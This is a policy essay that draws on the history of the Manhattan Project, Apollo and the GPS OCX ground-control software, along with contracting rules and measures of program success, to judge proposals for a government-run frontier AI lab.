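# How governments have managed complex, fast-moving technology programs, and what that record predicts for a government AI lab

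## The question and the terms needed to judge a program

Since the Second World War, governments have repeatedly tried to build technology that nobody had built before. The United States made an atomic bomb and landed people on the Moon. Japan's government spent a decade on a new kind of computer, and Britain's tried to give the English health service a shared system of electronic records. Some of these programs delivered what their sponsors wanted, while others delivered late or never. This history is useful now because some people want a government to build or take over a frontier AI lab, an organization that trains AI models among the most capable of the day.

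In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) prefers the Apollo program as a model because the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single use. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them, and cites American successes in spaceflight and nuclear power.

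Critics answer that governments run software programs badly. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the economist Jeremy Nighohossian pointed to outdated tax systems and to Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website that failed at its launch. He predicted that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished. Writers at Harvard's Belfer Center claimed more broadly that government technology projects "fail by default."

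Each side has its famous cases, but none of them obviously resembles a frontier AI lab. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, doubts that a government could afford the staff, yet he thinks it absurd to liken leadership in AI to the rollout of a generic web service. Judging whether Apollo or Healthcare.gov is the better guide requires knowing what job the government did in each case, on what terms it paid, and what would have counted as success.

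### What job the government does

The word "nationalization" doesn't settle much here, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out. Senator Bernie Sanders (not the Sanders who writes with Schneier) wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes the idea. A shareholding decides who collects the profits. It leaves open who hires the engineers and who tells them what to build. On that question a state has five main options:

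- It can run its own laboratory, with public employees doing the research. The National Energy Technology Laboratory works this way. It is the only one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories that the government both owns and operates, according to Anderson, in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*.
- It can own a laboratory that a contractor operates. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, is one of the department's other 16.
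- It can hire a prime contractor, a company that holds the main contract and manages the other suppliers. Lockheed Martin does this for the F-35 fighter.
- It can buy a finished service at a fixed price. NASA pays SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station in spacecraft that SpaceX owns.
- It can fund outside research, as the National Science Foundation does when it gives a university a grant.

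Governments mix these. The National Energy Technology Laboratory does its own research and also pays for research elsewhere.

The contractor-operated laboratory matters most to the AI debate because people who propose "a national lab for AI" are usually invoking this model, knowingly or not. The Department of Energy (2021) traces the arrangement to the Manhattan Project. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 research centers that contractors run for federal agencies. They accounted for more than $31 billion of federal research spending in fiscal 2024, and their share of all federally funded research rose from 5 percent in 1953 to 17 percent in 2024. The arrangement is attractive partly because many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's employees.

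Schneier and Sanders want public AI labs "akin to national labs," with researchers' pay in line with the civil service. These aims are hard to reconcile, because contractors run most national laboratories, and a main benefit of using them is freedom from civil-service rules. A lab on civil-service pay would look more like the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory than like contractor-run Los Alamos.

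Gallo explains that before an agency sets up a contractor-operated center, it must establish that neither the government nor private firms can already meet the need as effectively, and that it has enough expertise to review the center's work. An agency that wanted a frontier AI center would have to make that case while private companies were training the best models in the world. It might succeed by arguing, for instance, that the work is too secret or too dangerous for a company.

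### Who pays when the cost goes up

Suppose an agency and a contractor agree on a job that both expect to cost $100 million, plus $8 million of profit. The work ends up costing $150 million.

Under a fixed-price contract, which pays an agreed sum for an agreed result, the agency pays $108 million and the contractor loses $42 million. Under a cost-plus contract, which repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee, the agency pays $158 million and the contractor still earns its $8 million fee.

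The fee stays at $8 million because current U.S. federal purchasing rules, in the *FAR Overhaul*, ban fees set as a percentage of whatever the contractor spends. With an 8 percent fee, the extra $50 million of cost would raise the fee to $12 million, so the contractor would profit from waste. The rules also treat the cost estimate in a cost-plus contract as a ceiling, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk unless the government approves more money. So when the first $100 million is gone, the agency can keep paying, or it can stop and own two-thirds of a system. Other contracts fall between cost-plus and fixed-price, with a formula that cuts the contractor's profit as costs rise and makes the contractor pay all costs above a set price.

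The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order issued on April 30, makes fixed-price contracts the default, on the grounds that repaying costs gives contractors little reason to control them. However, a fixed price may not always be best for taxpayers.

But someone has to bear the risk of uncertain costs. A contractor that cannot predict what an invention will cost may pad its price or decline to bid. It may also bid too low, face a $42 million loss, and start skimping on the work. The order exempts research and development from its requirement that agency heads approve the largest cost-plus contracts, and the purchasing rules allow cost-plus where an agency cannot define the work or estimate its cost well enough to fix a price.

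For AI, the rules would probably allow a cost-plus contract to train a new frontier model, which looks like research and development, but not one for access to a model that a company already sells. Such access is a commercial service, and agencies may not buy commercial services on a cost-plus basis.

### Who decides what to build, and when

Every contract rests on a statement of requirements, the written list of what a system must do. This list is easy to write for simple goods. Pahlka (2024), in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, told a Senate committee about Jez Humble, a technologist on a federal digital team who wanted to buy cloud computing. Cloud customers rent only as much computing as they turn out to need, but the contracting officer could not ask for bids without a fixed quantity. After more than two hours, the officer explained federal contracting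 by saying, "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags."

In waterfall development, a program fixes all its requirements first, then designs, builds and tests in sequence. Users see the result near the end, so a mistake in the requirements can stay hidden for years while engineers build it into the system. Many people trace the method to a 1970 paper by the engineer Winston Royce. But the 2020 draft of the *Agile Assessment Guide* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, notes that Royce called the sequence risky, because nobody would learn how the system behaved until the testing phase. He recommended moving back and forth between the steps.

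Iterative development is closer to what he had in mind. A team delivers small working versions to users, often within weeks, and revises the plan after each one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes how leading companies do this even for physical products, using digital models and early prototypes. At least every six months, they reconsider what users need and whether the product still makes sense. They hold back the largest sums until they have tested a design for a "minimum viable product," the smallest version that customers would find worth having.

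This creates difficulties for a government. Nobody can say exactly at the outset what the finished system will do or cost, and the legislators who fund it reasonably want to know both. Someone also has to judge each version and decide what comes next. Pahlka recommends that a core team, often on the government's own staff, do this and direct the contractors. Such a team is one form of in-house capability, meaning government engineers who can design, build or judge the technology. Without that capability, contractors end up judging their own work.

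The form of contract and the method of development also constrain each other. An agency that wants one fixed price for a whole system needs the full list of requirements on the day it signs, which pushes it toward waterfall. If it wants to iterate, it can reimburse the contractor's costs or buy the system in small pieces, each at a fixed price.

A government sometimes lets a contractor write the requirements for a program. A prime contractor normally builds to requirements that the government wrote. A lead systems integrator is a contractor that defines, buys and combines the parts of a system, which is work the government would otherwise do. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that agencies hired these firms mainly for "systems of systems," in which a computer network links many vehicles, ships and aircraft, and that the firms' duties could include writing the requirements.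 Such a company helps decide what the government needs and may then profit from that decision. Congress prohibited future contracts of this kind in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2008.

### Five measures of success

Suppose a coast guard orders software to plan search routes for its rescue crews. The program's baseline is the cost, schedule and performance promised on a stated date: $200 million, four years, and a search plan within five minutes of a distress call. Two years in, a company starts selling a phone app that produces a better plan in ten seconds, for $5 million a year. The coast guard finishes its own system anyway.

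| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost against baseline | Did it cost what the agency promised? | Pass: $190 million |
| Schedule | Did it arrive on the promised date? | Pass: four years |
| Technical performance | Does it do what the requirements demand? | Pass: a plan in three minutes |
| Actual use | Do the intended users rely on it? | Fail: crews prefer the app |
| Value compared with the alternative | Was it worth more than the best other option? | Fail: ten years of the app would cost $50 million |

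An auditor who looked only at cost, schedule and performance would consider this program a model. In a different version of the story, the software costs $400 million, arrives three years late and takes eight minutes to produce a plan. But no app ever appears, and crews use the software on every rescue and find people they would otherwise have lost. That version of the program misses its whole baseline but may still have been a good use of public money.

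Real programs can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. The US Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, reached production, and the program made nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions. GAO reports that these units fell short of what soldiers needed and will go into storage, except for some that the Army may use for testing. A count of units built would not have shown this shortfall. GAO also reports that the Defense Department often judges success by how fast a program spends its budget, which is not one of the measures in the table.

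Cost against baseline depends on which baseline one picks, even though it sounds like the most objective of the five. By June 2025, the estimated cost of the Air Force's Sentinel missile program was more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion (about 37 percent) above the initial estimate. The Air Force is now restructuring the program, and if it sets a new baseline at the higher figure, the same missile could finish on budget. Changes in quantity can also mislead, because programs in trouble often buy fewer units for the same money. Analysts therefore normally state a cost overrun, meaning spending above the baseline, as a percentage after removing the effects of inflation and changes in quantity.

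Value compared with the alternative is the measure that matters most to a taxpayer, but it is the hardest to establish because it requires guessing what would have happened if the government had bought from a company, waited, or done nothing.

### What makes a program fast-moving

The coast guard's software lost its value because something better appeared before the engineers finished. A program is fast-moving when the technology or the need is likely to change before delivery. This depends on both how quickly things change outside the program and how long the program takes to deliver. A dam can take twelve years without being fast-moving, since concrete and rivers will be much the same at the end, but a phone that took that long would be obsolete on delivery. The need can also change while the technology stays the same, as when an army orders vehicles for one kind of war and then has to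 fight another.

By GAO's count, major American weapon programs now expect to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, while commercial technology is replaced in months. Frontier AI is an extreme case because, as Schneier and Sanders observe, a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 12-year program would span 24 generations of models. No government would plan an AI lab on quite that schedule, but even with a two-year gap between approval and first model, the lab would be building to requirements set four generations earlier.

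Delivering sooner helps because it leaves less time for the world to change. Being willing to cancel a program also helps. The companies that GAO studied drop weak ideas before making large investments. If the coast guard had canceled its software when the app came out, it would have written off two years of spending, but its crews would have had the better tool two years earlier.

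## The Manhattan Project and Apollo, 1942–1972

The Manhattan Project cost far more than planned. An early estimate put the cost of an atomic bomb at about $148 million, with spending to end in 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, roughly fifteen times as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The bomb also came too late to use against Germany, whose suspected weapons program had prompted the effort. Even so, people who want a government to build something difficult nearly always cite the project as a success, because the bombs worked less than three years after it began in earnest.

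### How Groves ran the Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt tentatively approved building an atomic bomb in January 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers took on the job. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon, in charge. Within days he ordered the purchase of a huge site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and persuaded the War Production Board to give him its top priority rating, which let him take scarce materials ahead of other war programs. He answered to a committee of a few senior officials. One organization handled land, contracts, power, water and secrecy, and it built entire towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*.

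Congress hardly supervised the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions or wanted to visit. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about.

The money paid for several methods at once, because nobody knew how to make enough material that could sustain a nuclear explosion. One candidate was uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is chemically identical to the common form, so the two can be separated only by their tiny difference in weight. Groves built one plant that did this with magnets and another that forced uranium gas through porous barriers, and in 1944 he added a third that used heat. Meanwhile, reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were making plutonium, a different bomb material. None of the uranium plants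 did well enough alone, so the operators ended up running them in sequence, each feeding the next.

In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that Hanford's plutonium would go off too early in the simple design they had planned, which fired one piece of material into another. They reorganized the laboratory around a much harder design that used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. If that design had failed, the project would still have had the uranium bomb.

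Groves left the industrial work to private companies. DuPont built and ran Hanford, Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, and Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant. The University of California operated Los Alamos. DuPont's contract covered its costs and paid a fee of one dollar, because the company did not want to look like a war profiteer.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each consumed 0.4 percent of U.S. gross domestic product (GDP) in their peak years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chessen and Martell, who prefer Apollo as a model for AI, treat that peak figure as the annual rate for both programs, but dividing each program's total cost by GDP over the same years gives an average of about 0.2 percent.

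### What Apollo cost

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Accounts differ on the cost estimate that NASA's staff gave James Webb, who ran the agency. In *Now add five and double it…*, Davies (2013) retells a version in which NASA's estimators arrived at about $7 billion and their managers padded it to between $10 billion and $12 billion. In *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, which relies on Piers Bizony's book about Webb, the staff began at $10 billion. Webb objected that they were assuming everything would work every time, and they came back with $13 billion. He then told Congress that Apollo would cost more than $20 billion, an increase he described to colleagues as an "administrator's discount."

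Apollo's final cost is hard to pin down because estimates include different expenses. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, used NASA's yearly budget submissions to estimate that the program cost $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Of the $25.8 billion, $20.6 billion went directly to spacecraft, rockets and operations, and the rest paid for buildings, salaries and overhead. A common figure of $19.4 billion, which the Congressional Research Service also used, leaves out buildings, salaries and overhead, as well as some of the direct spending. Adding the Gemini flights and robotic probes that prepared for Apollo brings Dreier's total to $28 billion.

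Apollo cost about 29 percent more than $20 billion, before adjustment for inflation, and more than three and a half times the $7 billion estimate. It has a reputation for finishing near its budget largely because Webb did not believe his own estimators.

Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues that this early money helped Apollo succeed, because programs without it leave hard problems unsolved until those problems cause delays.

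### Engineers who could overrule a contractor

At the peak, contractors employed roughly ten people on NASA's programs for every one NASA employed. North American Aviation built the command module, where the astronauts lived, and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. Grumman built the lunar module, which landed on the moon. But NASA's engineers understood the technology well enough to make the big decisions themselves.

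The most important of these was how to get to the Moon. Kennedy had fixed the goal and the deadline, but NASA spent fourteen months choosing the method. The obvious plan was to launch one large ship, land it and fly it home. This needed a rocket about twice as powerful as any then under discussion (Johnson and Giller, 1971, *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*). Another plan had the ship meet a fuel tanker in Earth orbit. A third left the main ship circling the Moon while a small, light craft went down and came back. The two would then have to dock a quarter of a million miles from help, which frightened people. But engineers at NASA's Langley center showed that the third plan would save a lot of weight and simplify much else, so NASA adopted it in July 1962.

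George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight at NASA in 1963, made another unpopular choice when he ordered the rocket engineers in Alabama to test every stage of the Saturn V together on its first launch. They had planned to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top, then add the real ones over several flights, but Mueller thought this would miss the deadline. His approach, known as all-up testing, saves rockets and time if the parts work, but a failure in a lower stage can destroy the stages above it before anyone learns whether they work. The engineers therefore had to test each stage very thoroughly on the ground.

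The first Saturn V flew well in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, two of its engines shut down early, and its third stage failed to restart in orbit. NASA diagnosed the faults and put three astronauts on the next Saturn V, which sent them to the Moon that December. If the second flight had gone worse, historians would probably describe all-up testing as reckless.

NASA's supervision of its contractors had limits too. By late 1965, both of North American's big Apollo contracts were behind schedule and over budget. Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed the Apollo program, took a review team to the company. The team criticized its planning, cost control and workmanship, and in December Phillips wrote to the company's president that he could find no solid basis for confidence in its future performance. An agency without its own engineers could hardly have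 carried out such a review.

Thirteen months later, on January 27, 1967, a fire in a command module killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch pad rehearsal. Investigators found poor wiring and a lot of flammable material in the cabin. North American bore some of the blame, but NASA had chosen to fill the cabin with high-pressure pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. NASA had also accepted a hatch that opened inward. When a senator asked about the Phillips review at a hearing, Webb appeared not to know that it existed.

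The company and NASA both replaced the managers responsible for the spacecraft. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch. NASA also tightened its control over changes. Its managers presumed that any change was undesirable because, as NASA later explained, even a simple one voided all previous testing and flight experience. Panels ruled on minor changes, and a senior board ruled on any that could affect a schedule or a mission. *Chariots For Apollo* records that American astronauts did not fly again until October 1968, nearly two years after the last Gemini mission.

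### The guidance software

In August 1961, 76 days after Kennedy's speech, NASA awarded the first major Apollo contract to MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory without holding a competition. The laboratory, which had designed the guidance for the Navy's Polaris missile, was to develop Apollo's guidance system, including a computer for each spacecraft and the software to run on it. Few people thought of the software as a serious risk. Richard Battin, who was in charge of it, recalls in *Some Funny Things Happened on the Way to the Moon* that his wife begged him not to tell their friends he was running "Apollo Software."

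The laboratory started with a small group of engineers who wrote their own code, on the theory that an engineer could learn programming more easily than a programmer could learn spacecraft guidance. This worked until the group had to grow. People with both skills were scarce, and the managers had badly underestimated how much testing the programs would need. Battin says the work was understaffed for "a very long time." Software did not overtake hardware as the main task of the laboratory's Apollo division until November 1966, according to Johnson and Giller. By then the staff had been working on five sets of flight programs at once, and the next year they worked on six.

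The laboratory hired many of the extra programmers through subcontractors so that it could add people quickly without promising them permanent jobs. The effort employed 350 people at its height and took 1,400 person-years before the first landing, according to Universe Today's *The Story of the Apollo Guidance Computer, Part 3*. Rankin (1972), in *A Model of the Cost of Software Development*, put the cost up to the landing at about $45 million. That works out to some $32,000 per person-year, including computer time, which is plausible for the period and suggests the two estimates are roughly consistent. The software was essential for landing but accounted for only about a fifth of one percent of Apollo's cost.

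The Apollo guidance computer had very little memory. The 1961 design had 4,096 16-bit words of fixed memory. When an engineer worked out how to double this, MIT's Richard Battin was delighted, but a NASA manager complained that MIT had told him 4,000 words were enough. The computer that went to the Moon had 36,864 words of fixed memory and 2,048 that it could change in flight, a total of 76 kilobytes. Programmers used each changeable location for six or seven purposes during a mission and had to prove that no two uses would conflict.

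Workers at Raytheon stored programs in fixed memory by threading wires through tiny magnetic rings for ones and past them for zeros. This took about six weeks, and the programs also had to be tested, so nobody could change them in the last two months before a launch. Some of Battin's colleagues hated this rule, but he came to think it was good discipline because people design more carefully when they cannot make last-minute changes.

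In 1966 NASA sent Bill Tindall, a mission planner from Houston, to help bring the Apollo software under control. The software was outgrowing the computer's memory, so NASA and MIT held three meetings to cut whatever they could do without, on May 13, 1966, January 13, 1967 and August 28, 1967. The engineers called them "Black Friday" meetings. Johnson and Giller write that they became emotional because people disagreed about what was essential, but the cuts made everything essential fit. Many technology programs never make such cuts, because no physical limit stops their requirements from growing.

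The last meeting took place seven months after the fire. The pause in crewed flights that the fire caused probably allowed badly needed time for work on the software.

From 1967 on, Tindall also ran regular meetings that brought astronauts, flight controllers, engineers and contractors together with someone who had the authority to settle arguments. The astronaut Dave Scott believed Tindall's efforts were crucial to improving relations within the program after the fire, according to NASA's *Bill Tindall Master Integrator of Gemini and Apollo* (2023).

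Johnson and Giller write that schedules kept slipping partly because nobody could list all the tasks at the outset. Working out what the tasks were was part of the job. A few slow tasks also held up everything else. Managers were slow to pass bad news up the line because each first wanted to check that it was as bad as it sounded. MIT's engineers had trouble getting even basic facts about the spacecraft. Other contractors did not want to release figures that might change, so the official channel for sharing data broke down and the engineers telephoned people they knew.

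The process that eventually worked combined the two methods of development described earlier. NASA approved a written specification for each flight, and testing was very strict, but development was iterative. Each set of programs grew out of an earlier one, and most of the early sets flew without a crew or stayed in Earth orbit. Rankin found that writing a new word of code cost about $49 and testing cost about $13 a word, before computer time. Because the laboratory retested every word in each release, old or new, testing ended up costing about as much as coding.

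During the first landing, on July 20, 1969, the computer had more work than it could finish and began flashing alarms. Each time, it discarded its schedule of computations and rebuilt it. According to MIT News, the programmers had added this feature to protect against a flicker in the power supply and had tested it in simulations by pressing a restart button. Nobody had wanted to try it during a Moon landing, but it kept the essential calculations going.

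### What most programs lack

Both programs had a simple goal that did not change. Apollo's task was the same in 1969 as in 1961. A rival could have landed on the Moon first, which would have been a setback, but no company was going to start selling a cheaper Moon landing partway through the program. In that sense, Apollo was much less exposed to outside change than a program to build software for an office or an army.

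Both programs also had clear tests of success. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, point out that after the first explosion, in July 1945, everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. They add that physicists had settled the main principles of fission before the project began, so the work was mostly engineering. This is broadly right, although the trouble with plutonium in 1944 shows that some of the science was still unknown.

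The war guaranteed priority to Groves's program but not to Webb's. Opposition to Apollo's cost peaked in the spring and summer of 1963, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, and former President Eisenhower said the program was not worth the taxes. Webb had feared such opposition from the start. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that he tried, without much success, to bind future presidents and Congresses to the program. Apollo still got its money early.

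Money alone would not have made the Manhattan Project and Apollo succeed. The Congressional Research Service compares both programs with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. Over 35 years, that research cost more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation, and most observers consider it less successful. It was supposed to diversify energy supplies, protect the environment and produce things that companies could sell, and these goals sometimes conflicted. Its results also had to appeal to private customers, whereas the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing.

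### After the goal

The two programs show that a government can reach a hard, well-defined goal once, if it is willing to pay nearly anything. They are therefore poor evidence that it can control costs, and they offer almost no evidence about whether it can keep a product competitive year after year.

The Manhattan Project's work continued after the war because the government still wanted nuclear weapons, and it created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over. Whether that counts as success depends on more than engineering. Martin and Halina note that some of the project's scientists warned against using the bomb and predicted an arms race, but had no effective way to influence what happened next.

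Demand for Apollo's hardware collapsed. Webb stopped further production of the Saturn V in August 1968, almost a year before the first Moon landing, because he could not get the money to continue. NASA canceled its last three planned landings in 1970, and the sixth and final landing crew came home in December 1972. In its next budget proposal, NASA wrote that the program had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required." One leftover Saturn V launched the Skylab space station in 1973, the last Apollo spacecraft flew in 1975 to meet a Soviet crew in orbit, and most of the remaining hardware is now in museums.

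## GPS and the failed replacement of its control software, 1973–2026

Unlike Apollo, which ended once the last crew came home, a navigation system has to work every day for as long as people rely on it. The Global Positioning System (GPS) has done so since 1995, but an attempt to replace the software that controls its satellites failed. In April 2026 the Pentagon canceled the new software after spending more than $6 billion on it and went back to upgrading the old software.

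### How GPS works and how it began

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time on its atomic clock. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second throws off every distance by 300 meters. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite, which gives it four measurements to solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error.

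The satellites' clocks drift too, and their orbits shift slightly. Seventeen monitoring stations around the world track the signals, according to GAO's *GPS* (2015). Software at a control center in Colorado calculates corrections and sends them to the satellites through ground antennas. Without these corrections, the positions that GPS receivers calculate would gradually become less accurate.

In the early 1970s the Navy and the Air Force had rival plans for satellite navigation. The Navy had put accurate clocks in orbit to test them. The Air Force had designed a coded signal that resisted jamming and let many satellites share one frequency. In 1973 the Pentagon set up a joint program office under an Air Force colonel, Bradford Parkinson, with officers from the other services. The Pentagon rejected his first proposal, which was largely the Air Force's design. He and about a dozen colleagues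 spent the Labor Day weekend reworking it. They kept the Air Force's signal, adopted the Navy's idea of using atomic clocks on the satellites, and chose orbits closer to those the Navy preferred. The Pentagon approved this version in December.

The approval covered only a trial. The office tested receivers in the Arizona desert, at first using ground transmitters in place of satellites. By the end of 1978 it had four satellites in orbit, just enough to give a full position over the test range for a few hours a day.

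Paying for the rest of the system was harder. The Pentagon cut the budget by about 30 percent in 1979 and shrank the planned fleet from 24 satellites to 18, though it later restored the other six. The Air Force had to pay for a system that every service would use, and in the early 1980s it tried to drop GPS. The Secretary of Defense's office put the money back. The Air Force declared GPS fully operational in April 1995, about a decade later than originally planned, but users had a working system long before then. American forces navigated with an incomplete set of 16 satellites in the 1991 Gulf War.

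### The new control software

From 2005 the Air Force launched satellites that could send M-code, an encrypted military signal that is harder to jam. The control software on the ground could not operate the new signal. In 2007 the Air Force began work on a replacement, the Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX. It paid Northrop Grumman and Raytheon about $160 million each to build competing prototypes, and in February 2010 it gave Raytheon an $886 million contract to build the system. Block 1, due in August 2015, would control old and new satellites. Block 2, due in March 2016, would add full control of M-code and a new civilian signal.

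The contract was cost-plus, and the Air Force signed it before anyone had completed a preliminary design. It made its first detailed cost estimate almost three years later, and by then it expected the $886 million contract to cost about $1.6 billion. The official date for Block 1 kept moving:

| When officials gave the date | Date for Block 1 | Time still to go |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | August 2015 | 5 years 6 months |
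| November 2012 | October 2016 | 3 years 11 months |
| June 2014 | November 2018 | 4 years 5 months |
| December 2015 | July 2021 | 5 years 7 months |
| September 2018 | April 2022 | 3 years 7 months |
| December 2021 | March 2023 | 1 year 3 months |
| December 2022 | May 2024 | 1 year 5 months |

After nearly six years of work, OCX was slightly further from completion than when Raytheon signed the contract. The estimate for the whole program, including the prototypes and the government's own costs, had risen from $3.4 billion to $4.2 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX)* (2016).

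In June 2016 the cost of OCX passed a legal limit at which the Pentagon must cancel a program or certify that it is essential. Officials considered canceling it but called that "simply unworkable" because designing and fielding another ground system would take too long, according to Eurasia Review's *DoD Decision Breathes New Life Into Critical OCX Satellite Program*. They certified OCX and gave Raytheon more time.

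Raytheon finished writing the software for Blocks 1 and 2 in August 2019, but testing and integration took nearly six more years. In an August 2022 rehearsal for the main qualification test, only about half of the tests passed at first, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* for that year.

The Space Force, which had taken over GPS from the Air Force, formally accepted OCX in July 2025. The program office had to approve multiple waivers to do so, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The system appeared nearly finished, since it met all of its most important performance requirements except the one for keeping GPS time accurate. The interim plan was to let the old system steer the clocks while testing continued.

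But acceptance only meant that Raytheon had delivered the software under its contract. The Space Force still had to connect it to the rest of GPS and test everything together, and those tests revealed problems in every subsystem. Government testers also tried functions that nobody had tested before, such as maneuvering satellites and scheduling operations, and found more defects. Some of the defects affected M-code handling, satellite management, and cybersecurity. Colonel Stephen Hobbs, whose unit runs GPS, said that switching to OCX would have put existing military and civilian services at risk.

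Between September and November 2025, the Space Force ran two studies in parallel, one on finishing OCX and the other on upgrading the old system to do the same job. It concluded that finishing OCX was much riskier. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, canceled the program on April 17, 2026. Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026) reported that budget documents released earlier that month still included a request for about $332 million for OCX in the next fiscal year.

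### What it cost, and what the satellites still can't do

The U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) puts the program's cost at about $6.27 billion as of January 2026, which covers all of Raytheon's funding plus government testing and support. GAO says the program spent more than $7 billion.

Inflation probably explains most of the gap. GAO's annual assessment uses fiscal 2025 dollars. It lists $3.19 billion for software, or 41.27 percent of the total, which implies a total of about $7.7 billion. GAO also reports that the program had spent over 90 percent of its money, or roughly $7 billion. The Space Force appears to have added up each year's payments without adjusting for inflation. Much of the spending happened a decade or more ago, so converting to 2025 dollars would add something like a quarter, more than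 enough to close the gap.

The replacement control system never took control of the satellites, and its cost rose about 84 percent after adjusting for inflation, from $3.4 billion to $6.27 billion. The unadjusted figure of $7.7 billion is more than double the original, but part of that increase is inflation.

The GPS satellites still work, and ordinary users would not have noticed the cancellation, but the newer satellites could do more with better software. The last of the GPS III satellites, which are more precise and harder to jam than earlier ones, launched four days after the cancellation. The Space Force has never been able to use their improvements fully, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract*. Upgrades to the old software do give military users access to M-code. But when the Air Force planned in 2015 to run GPS III satellites from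 the old system, it expected to operate them like the previous generation, without their new civilian signal.

Satellites can also wear out before anyone uses their features. In 2015, GAO estimated that the first satellite able to send M-code, launched in 2005, had only a better-than-even chance of still working in October 2023.

OCX is only partly to blame for this waste, because M-code also needs new receivers and the military has been late with those too. Even if a fully working OCX had been delivered in 2016, few military users would have been able to use M-code. The receiver card for aircraft and ships is not due to begin its operational test on a Navy destroyer until May 2027, and fitting new receivers across the military could take another decade or more.

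### Why the old system kept going

The software that OCX was supposed to replace dates only from 2007, when the Air Force fielded it in place of a mainframe system, Via Satellite (2026) reported. The Air Force has been adding to the software ever since. When OCX fell behind, the Air Force paid Lockheed Martin to adapt the existing software to fly GPS III satellites, and it began another project to provide limited use of M-code. In 2015 it estimated that the GPS III adaptation would cost $105 million, a small fraction of the cost of OCX.

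If an upgrade to a working system fails, operators can keep using the version they had before. It also needs to add only one ability at a time, whereas OCX had to reproduce everything the old system did, add new functions, meet stricter security rules, and then take over about 30 satellites without interrupting a service used worldwide. The old system also improved while OCX was late, and by 2025 it was much better than it had been when the Air Force decided to replace it.

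The existing satellites also lasted longer than expected, which gave the program more time. In 2010 GAO warned that a two-year delay to GPS III could leave the Air Force able to guarantee only about 18 working satellites by around 2018, when it needed 24. GPS III then slipped by three years, but the shortage never came. In 2012 engineers found that charging the batteries more slowly at certain times of year made them last longer. This change did more to protect GPS in those years than OCX did. Together with other good news about reliability, it raised the expected life of one common type of satellite from 14.8 years to 20.4.

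Still, the comparison is not fair, because the upgrades gave users less than OCX promised, and the Space Force has yet to show that they can meet all of the OCX requirements. It expects to be ready to control the next generation of satellites, GPS IIIF, in 2028 or 2029, although the first is due for delivery in April 2027. Canceling OCX will look less wise if the upgrades stall.

### What went wrong

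**Cybersecurity.** The Pentagon had routinely waived some of its security rules for earlier programs, and Raytheon assumed it would do so again, but the Air Force waived none for OCX. Raytheon officials said they did not understand the full extent of the requirements until as late as 2013, three years into the contract. Then IBM sold the product line that included OCX's computers to Lenovo, and the government considered the risk of foreign ownership unacceptable. Raytheon had to qualify the software on the IBM machines while setting it up again on Hewlett-Packard ones.

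This explains much of the early cost growth and some of the later delay, but it doesn't explain the final failure very well. According to program officials, most of the confusion about requirements was over by early 2015, a decade before the integrated tests. Problems with navigation, timing and general stability would have caused OCX to fail even if it had faced no threat of attack.

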